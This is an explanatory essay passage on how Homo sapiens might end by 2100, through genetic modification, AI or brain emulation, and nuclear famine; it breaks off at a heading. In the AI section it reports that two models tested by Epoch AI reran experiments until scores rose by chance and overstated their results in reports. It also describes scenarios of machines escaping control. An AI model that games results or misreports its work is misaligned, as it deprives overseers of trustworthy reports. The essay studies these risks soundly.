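The interbreeding test for a species works best on populations that live at the same time and meet in the wild. Palaeontologists can't apply it to fossils, so they rely on anatomy, and geneticists may look for a lineage with distinctive DNA. These criteria can give conflicting results. Neanderthals had distinctive skulls, and most researchers give them their own species name, but some prefer to call them a subspecies of *Homo sapiens* because they interbred with our ancestors.

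Gradual change makes it harder to say when a new species begins. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring of hills around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but rarely where its two ends meet in the south. There is no obvious place to divide them into separate species. A lineage that changes slowly over time has the same structure, so any date for the start of a new species is a convention.

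Modified people might count as a new species by their anatomy or DNA while still having healthy children with everyone else. The interbreeding test is much harder to meet, so anyone who forecasts the end of *Homo sapiens* through modification should say which test they mean.

### Culture and genes

Bostrom attributes most of the difference between our lives and those of early hunter-gatherers to technology rather than genetics. He defines technology very broadly, as all useful information that people can pass on through culture, including language, institutions and bookkeeping. A useful idea can reach millions of unrelated people within a year, whereas genes pass only from parents to children, once a generation.

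Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that culture now drives human adaptation more than genes do, partly because it solves problems before natural selection can. Glasses help short-sighted people, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so the genes involved matter less for survival. Culture can also direct genetic change. Where people kept dairy animals, gene variants that let adults digest milk became common, though this took thousands of years.

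A change in people's bodies can also look genetic when it isn't. Biologists often struggle to separate genetic evolution from the direct effects of a new environment, according to *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*. South Korean women born in 1996 grew about 20 cm taller than those born a century earlier, mainly because of better food and health. That is about three standard deviations in four generations, roughly ten times the typical rate in the plant study. If food ran short again, later generations would be shorter. Culture can therefore transform how people live and even what they look like without bringing *Homo sapiens* closer to its end.

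### The breeder's equation

Farmers changed animals and crops by choosing which ones would breed. The breeder's equation predicts how much a trait will shift in one generation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection difference, is the trait's average among the chosen parents minus its average in the whole population. h², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. R, the response, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next if the environment stays the same.

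The heritability of height is about 0.8 in well-fed populations. If only the taller half of men and women had children, the parents would be about 5.3 cm taller than average and their children about 4.3 cm taller. Selection is not this strong in any society. If taller people had slightly more children, so that the average parent, counted once per child, was a twentieth of a standard deviation taller than the population average, three generations would add less than 1 cm.

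### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, or *in vitro* fertilisation, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. With embryo selection, the laboratory first takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants on a trait. The parents can choose the embryo with the best score. The first child born after such screening was a girl called Aurea (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025, *Heritable polygenic editing*). Companies now sell scores for disease risks, and some also rank embryos by predicted IQ.

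The likely gain from embryo selection depends on how many embryos there are and how widely their scores differ. A polygenic score for height, based on about 12,000 places in the genome, has a standard deviation of about 4 cm across the population. Among full siblings, who share much of their DNA, it is 4 ÷ √2, or 2.8 cm. The highest-scoring of five embryos will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so as an adult it would be expected to be about 3.3 cm taller than an embryo chosen at random.

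Predictors of intelligence are much weaker. Published ones explain roughly 5 to 10 percent of the variation in test scores, though companies claim more. The table compares a predictor that explains 10 percent with one that perfectly predicts the genetic effects that add up across genes. The figures for the perfect predictor use Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2014 assumption that the standard deviation among siblings is 7.5 IQ points.

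| Embryos to choose from | Height, current predictor | IQ, current predictor | IQ, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 cm | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 3.3 cm | 4 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 4.4 cm | 5 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 7.1 cm | 8 points | 19 points |

Real gains would be smaller. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), a clinic typically collects 10 to 20 eggs, only a few of which become embryos ready for transfer, and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth. Scores also work less well within families than between them, because they partly reflect the effects of home environment. They are even less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the studies' mostly European volunteers.

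Visscher and colleagues cite a calculation that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation. That figure fits a trait whose genetic predictor explains about an eighth of the variation. For height, which is unusually easy to predict, about 70 would be enough, still far more than a couple can produce. Because every embryo is an ordinary combination of its parents' genes, embryo selection can make a child slightly different from its siblings but not unlike anybody born before.

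### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

Laboratories could overcome the shortage of embryos if they learned to grow eggs and sperm from stem cells. They could then breed several generations without anyone being born. They would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and choose again. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years instead of 250.

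Shulman and Bostrom calculated that, with a perfect predictor of IQ, five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130. With the current predictor, five rounds would add at most about 26 points, and probably much less, because the predictor becomes less reliable as embryos become less genetically similar to the people whose DNA researchers used to build it. The 130-point figure is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, since nobody has ever scored anywhere near that far above average.

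Mice are the proof that the basic step is possible. As Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) recounts, Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs in 2016. The resulting pups were healthy and had young of their own. Human cells have been harder:

- In June 2026 Conception, an American company, announced that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown them into miniature ovaries containing early human eggs. It has not yet grown the eggs to maturity.
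- In August 2026 a University of Pennsylvania team reported making early sperm cells from human stem cells, which came from skin or blood according to Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026). EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* explains that the team combined them with cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. Some began the special cell division that produces sperm, but none matured fully.
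- In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nucleus of a skin cell into a human egg whose own nucleus they had removed, as Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* describes, and tried to make it discard half its chromosomes. In Scimex's *Human eggs made from skin cells can be fertilised*, the reproductive scientist Roger Sturmey welcomed the result but called the success rates comparatively low.

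Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, discusses claims that laboratories can already produce human sperm, and the scientific and safety problems that remain. *The need for new reproductive technologies is severe and pressing* (2026) identifies the poor quality of lab-made eggs, sperm and embryos as the main obstacle to their clinical use. Repeated selection would need reliable eggs and sperm in every round, and it would make the quality problem worse because errors could pass from one round to the next. No laboratory has completed even one round with human cells.

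### Editing embryos

Selection is limited to the variants that the parents have, but editing can add others. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair of the cut changes the sequence. A change made in an embryo's first cells can reach the whole body, including future eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third edited baby, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. He Jiankui went to prison for three years.

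CRISPR is dangerous in embryos because it cuts both strands of DNA, and embryos repair such cuts badly and can lose large parts of a chromosome. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried it at Columbia University on a gene that affects cholesterol and on two genes for a form of haemoglobin. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61 percent of the 77 cells examined for the cholesterol gene had the change in both copies, 23 percent had it in one and 16 percent in neither. Eight of 25 embryos injected with the protein after fertilisation developed to a late stage, but none of the 19 injected with the editor as RNA did.

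That first version, posted in June, reported no large deletions at the target sites. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, the version published in September did report large deletions, though fewer than with CRISPR, along with unpredictable changes elsewhere. Dieter Egli, who led the work, said that safe clinical use is not currently possible. A separate team used base editing purely for research, showing that human embryos need a gene called NANOG (University of Cambridge, 2026).

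Another obstacle is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells carry different edits. Jerabek and colleagues found it in seven of nine embryos. Testing can't reliably detect it, since a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells. If a fifth of an embryo's cells are unedited and the laboratory tests five at random, the chance that all five carry the edit is about one in three (0.8^5 = 0.33). Editing earlier might solve this, and Columbia University reports that in some experiments every cell had the intended change.

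Several companies want to edit the genes of human embryos. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. Undark quotes the biologist Max Berry as saying that with enough money someone could "probably get this done" abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies think the research needed to understand the risks will take much more than a decade. These estimates differ partly because a reckless attempt needs far less evidence than a responsible one. He Jiankui has already made gene-edited babies, though experts still don't consider it safe.

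Most traits depend on thousands of genes, so changing one will not remake a person. Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing the ten most useful variants for a disease might reduce the lifetime risk among people with edited genomes from 10 to 0.2 percent for type 2 diabetes, from 6 to 0.1 percent for coronary artery disease, from 5 to 0.6 percent for Alzheimer's disease, and from 15 to 9 percent for depression. Five edits could lower "bad" LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, more than selection among any feasible number of embryos could.

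These calculations rest on generous assumptions. They treat the variants linked to a disease as its causes, when many only lie near the true cause in the genome. If the two most important heart disease variants turned out not to be causes, the risk would fall by a factor of 9.5 instead of 32. A variant that protects against one disease may also raise the risk of another, and pushing a trait far from its usual value could reduce fertility or survival. Visscher and colleagues think it may take about 30 years before anyone can edit tens or hundreds of causal variants at once.

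Even that would be a small change compared with the difference between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, who could still interbreed. At around 30,000 places in the genome, nearly all living people share a newer DNA letter that Neanderthals lacked. Many proposed edits copy variants that some healthy people already carry. A child with hundreds of them might be exceptionally healthy, or exceptionally clever if the predictions held, but there is no reason to think the edits would prevent the child from later having children with an unedited partner.

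### How much of the population could change by 2100

Suppose heritable modification begins in 2040 and the modified share of births rises evenly from zero to 50 percent in 2100. At 130 million births a year, 7.8 billion people would be born over those 60 years. The modified share would average 25 percent, so 1.95 billion of them would be modified. If all the modified people were still alive in 2100, they would make up about 20 percent of a population of ten billion.

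| Modified share of births | Modified people alive in 2100 | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as slowly as IVF has, to 0.8 percent | 30 million | 0.3 percent |
| Rises to 10 percent | 390 million | 4 percent |
| Rises to 50 percent | 1.95 billion | 20 percent |
| Rises to 100 percent | 3.9 billion | 39 percent |
| 100 percent from 2040 onwards | 7.8 billion | 78 percent |

IVF, in the first row, is the closest to a precedent. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries* puts IVF births at about 800,000 a year, or 0.6 percent of births worldwide. The US share was 2.6 percent in 2023. Modification that relied on IVF could spread faster if it offered something fertile couples badly wanted, but they would still have to accept the cost, the hormone injections and the surgery to collect eggs. Medical need alone would lead few couples to use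 it. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would pass a serious genetic disease to every embryo.

Inheritance would spread the changes without further visits to a clinic. If 10 percent of people were modified and chose partners at random, 19 percent of babies would have at least one modified parent. The table's shares of births include these children. But a child with one modified parent would inherit only about half of that parent's extra variants, and a grandchild about a quarter, so more people would carry modifications but each carrier would have fewer on average.

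A faster laboratory technique makes almost no difference to these numbers. Ten rounds of selection might take five years instead of 250, but the resulting child would still need at least 20 years to grow up and have children, and everyone born earlier would still be around. The same delay affects other uses of the technology. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a group that promotes human genetic engineering, told Undark he hopes a more intelligent next generation will have a better chance of managing artificial intelligence, but a child born in 2035 will be only 25 in 2060.

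Even the extreme case in the table's last row, which no one expects, would leave over two billion unmodified people in 2100. The youngest, born in 2039, could live until about 2150. Life-extending treatments, one possible part of Bostrom's posthuman condition, would keep them alive even longer. Changed births alone therefore could not end *Homo sapiens* by 2100. Either all the unmodified people would also have to die, or adults would have to be altered so deeply that they belonged to another species. Existing gene therapies change only some of a patient's cells and usually do not alter eggs or sperm.

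### Could humanity split in two?

A partial transformation could still produce a second human species alongside the first. In 1997 the biologist Lee Silver imagined a future in which rich families kept adding genes to their children and married one another, until they could no longer breed with everyone else. According to Undark, leaders of three professional societies warned in 2025 that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution.

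Two groups can be unequal for a very long time and still be able to interbreed, which is the weak point in this scenario. Many communities in India have married almost entirely among themselves for more than a thousand years. Aboriginal Australians lived largely apart from the peoples of Europe for some 50,000 years, or about 2,000 generations. Members of all these groups can have children together as easily as anyone else.

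Mixed marriages would also reduce the average genetic difference between the groups. If one in ten parents in each group came from the other group, the difference would halve in about three generations. If only one in a hundred did, halving it would take 34 generations, or about 850 years. Mixing would make separate species much less likely, but it might not prevent lasting inequality, because rich families could restore their advantage by modifying each new generation.

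Deliberate redesign could create a reproductive barrier faster than evolution does. In 2022 Chinese scientists reported that they had fused two chromosomes in mice, which could still breed, though less readily than ordinary mice. About one person in a thousand already has two fused chromosomes, usually without knowing it, and most of them can have children, although miscarriages are more common. A reliable barrier would therefore probably need many such changes. Few parents would pay for a modification that made most of the world's people unsuitable partners for their child, though a sect or an isolated settlement might if its members wanted their descendants to stay separate.

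Regulation will slow all of this, but it varies between countries. According to Undark, a rider to US spending bills has for about a decade stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Many other countries also have bans. Preventive, another American company, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry has suggested going abroad.

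Public opinion on gene editing depends on the question asked. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would use enhancement reluctantly, for fear that their children would fall behind. That fear could make enhancement much more common than it would be if only enthusiasts chose it. But enhancement could end the species only if every community that refused it, or was too poor or remote to be offered it, eventually adopted it or died out.

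## How soon machines or brain emulations could succeed us

Digital minds could spread much faster than genetic modifications, which can spread only as fast as children grow up. Bostrom points out that a mind running on a computer could be copied as quickly as any other large program, perhaps in minutes or hours, and that each copy would start with all the original's skills. If one such mind and its copies doubled in number every hour, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 hours, whereas the human population took about 48 years to double from four billion to eight.

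Nobody could keep up that rate, because every copy needs a computer to run on, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. But industry can grow much faster than a human population can. The software might be artificial intelligence (AI), which engineers build and train, or an emulation of a particular person's brain.

### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine able to design a better one. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, and thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1965 he called the process an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Both men relied on a feedback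 effect in which greater intelligence makes it easier to increase intelligence further.

Designers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Bostrom concludes that feedback can lead to an explosion only if ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next step. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design a successor twice as able as itself. If each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the one before, the successor finishes the next in nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and the first five take about three years altogether. If each is instead 2.5 times as hard, the second takes 15 months and the tenth more than seven years.

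Mathematically, the first case leads to infinitely many doublings within four years, which is physically impossible, so something would eventually stop the process. Bostrom adds that the rapid growth would have to last long enough to produce a posthuman condition.

Any part of the work that doesn't speed up will also limit how much faster the whole can go. If machines did 90 percent of AI research a hundred times faster and people did the remainder at their old speed, the research as a whole would go only about nine times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the slowest step at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Experiments also need computing power, and better ideas can make more efficient use of it but can't replace it.

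### Forecasts by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good considered it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge forecast in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. That period ended in 2023, but he also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and this wider range has not yet ended.

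The human era has not ended, but the first half of Vinge's forecast is harder to judge. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says AI models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". They could be better than people at many tasks without being better at all of them. If machines surpass people at every task in the next few years, Vinge's date for the technology will have been slightly too early. We would still know little about whether his second claim, about what happens to people afterwards, is right.

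The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a more gradual change, around 2045. He plotted progress in computing, communications and biotechnology, found that performance typically doubled every couple of years, and extended the curves into the future. Bostrom replies that the trends may not continue and that Kurzweil chose unusually fast-moving fields. The world economy, which reflects every useful invention, doubles about every 20 years. At that rate it grows fourfold in 40 years, while something that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold. Bostrom also mentions the historian Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. If Smil is right, technology as a whole has not been accelerating as Kurzweil describes.

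### Copying a brain

In Bostrom's account of how an emulation might work, technicians would scan a brain, perhaps by turning the tissue into a glass-like solid, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them through microscopes. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, reconstruct the network and add a mathematical model of how each type of neuron behaves. A supercomputer would then run the network. If this succeeded, the program would have the person's memory and personality.

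Better neuroscience could make up for a coarser scan or a slower computer, because researchers would know which details they could safely leave out instead of having to copy almost everything.

| Brain | Neurons | How many times more a human has | Most complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 285 million | Whole nervous system, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 620,000 | Whole brain, 2024 |
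| Mouse | About 70 million | 1,200 | One cubic millimetre, 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 | One cubic millimetre, 2024 |

The fly map, or *connectome*, comes from the international FlyWire project and includes about 50 million connections. Software did most of the tracing, but people spent roughly 33 person-years correcting it. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. The images of one cubic millimetre of human brain take up about 1,400 terabytes, so scanning a whole brain at that resolution would produce well over a billion terabytes.

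Researchers took 38 years to get from the worm map to the fly map, which covers 461 times as many neurons. That amounts to a doubling every 4.3 years. At that pace, they would map a whole human brain in about 2107, so producing a human emulation by the middle of the century would require much faster progress. Two maps are a poor basis for a forecast, though, and better tracing software could bring the date forward by decades.

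Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals change it. Work on the fly has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a simple model of about 127,000 fly neurons, and it correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which make the fly start feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body that could walk, groom and feed. But separate software turned the brain model's output into leg movements, so the map did not generate the behaviour on its own.

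Computing power may be a smaller obstacle than scanning. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Each second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. The team generated the wiring from statistics about mouse brains, so the simulation did not copy any particular mouse's cortex. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as their model.

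Nobody has yet made an emulation that reproduces an individual animal's memories and habits, even for a fly. Unless scanning becomes much easier, AI will probably match human researchers long before anyone emulates a human brain. It could then help to solve the scanning problem, so the date of the first human brain emulation depends partly on how soon AI reaches that level.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

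Good's feedback loop needs machines that improve machines. Companies have begun to measure how much of that work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index based on levels of automation, from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, but did none of it fully autonomously. In March, Claude had led about 1 percent.

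Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Claude investigated how staff carried out each task and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. Claude may misjudge its own contribution, and leading a quarter of the tasks doesn't necessarily mean producing a quarter of the progress. Still, errors in the ratings could explain the whole increase only if they had grown enormously in six months.

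In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, wrote most of the code Google put into use, but people still had to review it.

Google's leaders sounded more impressed. That same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company's AI development was accelerating and that its models had started helping to build their successors, as 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) reports. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called this kind of self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements don't necessarily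 contradict the safety report, because AI can do much of the programming without shortening the whole process if people spend the time saved waiting for experiments or checking results. The situation may also have changed between October and November. But the executives were giving interviews and promoting a product, while the report describes an assessment.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested something closer to what Good had in mind. They asked two models to invent a new training method, run the experiments and write up the results. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye measured success against a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

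OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for the extra time its own method took. It seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and both wrote reports that overstated how useful and original their methods were. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method during training did better but still fell short of it.

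A single test that uses one successful invention as its benchmark is a harsh standard, since many human projects also fail. The misleading reports may matter more than the low scores, because if people must check every result, they remain the slow part of the process however many experiments the machines can run.

The best outside evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

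Much of this estimate rests on how quickly Anthropic's models have improved on a set of benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the reasoning. A moderate acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but a doubling caused mainly by AI is much less certain, and neither is yet an intelligence explosion. If research goes twice as fast but each further improvement soon becomes three times as hard, progress will slow again.

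*When AI Builds AI*, from the American technology policy research centre CSET, warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. In the calculation with the doublings, for example, a machine's first improvement takes 12 months in both the fast and the slow case, so only later improvements show which case it was.

### Dates for AI that outperforms professionals

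In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

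Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect something similar much sooner. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which is known for the scenario *AI 2027*. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and think that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human AI researchers. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

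METR's assessment was their biggest reason for bringing these dates forward. They calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast, but also to be cautious about the new one, which comes from the same people and depends heavily on an estimate that could be far off.

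The institute's later dates are also open to doubt. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The institute also asked its question before Anthropic and METR published their figures.

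The word "every" in the institute's question makes its milestone hard to reach, because one occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years after AI had taken over most research. The early dates are therefore credible for AI research and less credible for all professional work, but 2047 now looks late for either. None of these milestones includes physical work, and to carry on without people, machines would also need to mine metals, repair power stations and build chips.

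### Becoming posthuman, coexistence and replacement

Machines could overtake people without ending the species. Much depends on whether people join the machines, live alongside them or disappear.

Bostrom thinks brain emulation would almost certainly bring about a posthuman condition, since emulated people could be extremely numerous, could control everything they sensed and would not age. The scanning method he describes destroys the brain, so a person who chose it would leave no living body behind. But *Homo sapiens* would live on in anyone who refused emulation, just as it would in anyone who refused to have their genes altered.

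Universal emulation could count as either kind of extinction. Humanity would have transformed itself if an emulation is the same person in a new form, but everyone would have died if it is only an accurate copy.

In the second outcome, people live beside machines more capable than they are. People might live comfortably, sharing the wealth while machines do the work, or their position might resemble that of chimpanzees, which survive where humans leave them enough forest. The population could stay at eight billion while losing all influence over its future, which might be an existential catastrophe but would not be extinction. For coexistence to last, machines that could remove people at any time would have to keep choosing not to, or people would have to keep the power to stop them.

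Replacement means that machines continue after humans have died out. This could happen violently, for example if people lost control of machines that then used biological weapons. It could also happen peacefully, if people preferred artificial companions and stopped having enough children, but that would be slow. With an average of one child per woman, the population would halve in each generation and take 23 generations, or nearly 700 years, to fall from eight billion to below a thousand. Even if nobody had a child after 2040, the youngest people would be only about 60 in 2100.

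The speed of software therefore brings forward the arrival of a capable successor much more than it brings forward the death of the last human. Machines could replace humanity by 2100 only if they killed people on a vast scale or almost everyone gave up their biological body.

### Would machine successors continue humanity?

Some people regard intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them "mind children" in 1988. Brin (1998), in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, compares people who imagine godlike descendants to parents who want their children to do better than they did, and hopes those descendants will look back with some respect on "souped-up cavemen". On this view, the important things about humanity are its knowledge, art and concern for others, and a machine that learned these from people could carry them further than another generation with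 the same bodies and weaknesses.

The comparison with children overlooks that parents don't normally have to disappear for their children to flourish, and that nobody doubts a child has feelings. A civilisation of machines might write symphonies and explore the galaxy without experiencing anything. If so, it would preserve human achievements, but nobody would be left to appreciate them.

But the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if the machines were conscious and lived better lives than people do, we might have good moral reason to let them replace us, just as we have reason to leave future generations a better world even if that requires modest sacrifices from us. Anyone who thinks only the quality of lives matters will find this hard to resist. Bernard Williams, by contrast, imagined benevolent and more enlightened aliens who concluded that the world would be better without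 humans, and thought it perfectly reasonable for a human to side with humanity anyway. Similarly, people do not usually think a parent should give up a child because another child would be happier.

The two positions are closer on how a replacement should happen. Shiller argues for a replacement that does little harm to existing people, which gives no support to killing them. Williams's loyalty to humans gives less guidance if everyone freely chooses to have no children. It would also be odd to treat a successor as a worthy heir merely because people built it, since a machine that exterminated its makers would hardly be carrying on their values. Good thought the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings.

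Brain emulations have the best claim to continue humanity, because they would remember human lives. But it would be especially hard to tell whether they were conscious. An accurate emulation of someone who believed she was conscious would say that it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would reproduce whatever made her say so. Even if the first volunteers seemed happy after being emulated, their families would not know whether they had survived.

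## Models of nuclear war, climate change and engineered disease

Nuclear war, climate change and engineered disease could each kill enormous numbers of people without leaving any successor to humanity. No past famine or epidemic closely resembles a war with thousands of nuclear weapons or the release of an engineered germ, so researchers rely on models. Most of these models estimate the number of deaths but not whether anyone would survive.

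### From warheads to famine

Most people would survive the explosions in a nuclear war. The explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as radioactive fallout, according to the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford University lecture announcement. The larger danger is nuclear winter, the years of cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun.

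Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, so it does little lasting harm to the climate. But in the stratosphere, above the weather, black soot can stay up for years, because sunlight heats it and the air it warms carries it higher. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose in this way, spread around the world and lasted for months, although it contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. A war between the United States and Russia might send up thousands of times as much. The science magazine Eos reports that in one model of such a war, sunlight at the ground falls by about 75 percent and rainfall by 58 percent.

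The best-known estimate of the resulting famine, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, comes from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). They start with the soot already in the upper air and model its effects on climate, harvests, fish catches and each country's food supply. In the largest war they simulate, 4,400 weapons hit cities and send up 150 million tonnes of soot. Farmland cools by almost 15 °C at worst, and within four years the main crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories. A separate model of corn alone shows a similar drop, 80 percent, for the same amount of soot, according to PreventionWeb.

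Xia and colleagues then estimate how many people each country could feed without international food trade. They assume that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now grown for animals goes to people instead. They also assume that as many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else gets nothing. They use the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. The first three wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

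| Soot in the upper air | Weapons used on cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of the second year | Still fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
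| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

In the largest war, sharing food equally would be worse than giving most people nothing, because nobody could live on an equal share for long. The world's food supply would fall by 77 percent, from about 2,855 kilocalories per person per day to about 650, which is as little as some camp inmates got in the Second World War.

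The model assumes that farmers don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and that nobody turns to substitute foods such as seaweed, which makes the famine worse than it need be. It also assumes that farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and seed, and that no sudden frost kills their plants, which makes the famine milder. The death toll from a given amount of soot could therefore be higher or lower than the figure in the table.

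Trade matters greatly in the middle of the range of soot scenarios. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people starve if each country keeps its own food, but there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food worldwide. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled the 150-million-tonne case with and without trade. They concluded that continued trade and very rapid changes in food production could prevent many, perhaps all, of the deaths.

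However, governments would have to keep exporting grain after a nuclear war, and they might not. Exporters restricted rice sales in 2007–08 over a far smaller shortage. Using a network model of the food trade, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* that a sudden loss of sunlight would cut imports by 50 to 100 percent in many countries.

### Would the soot rise high enough?

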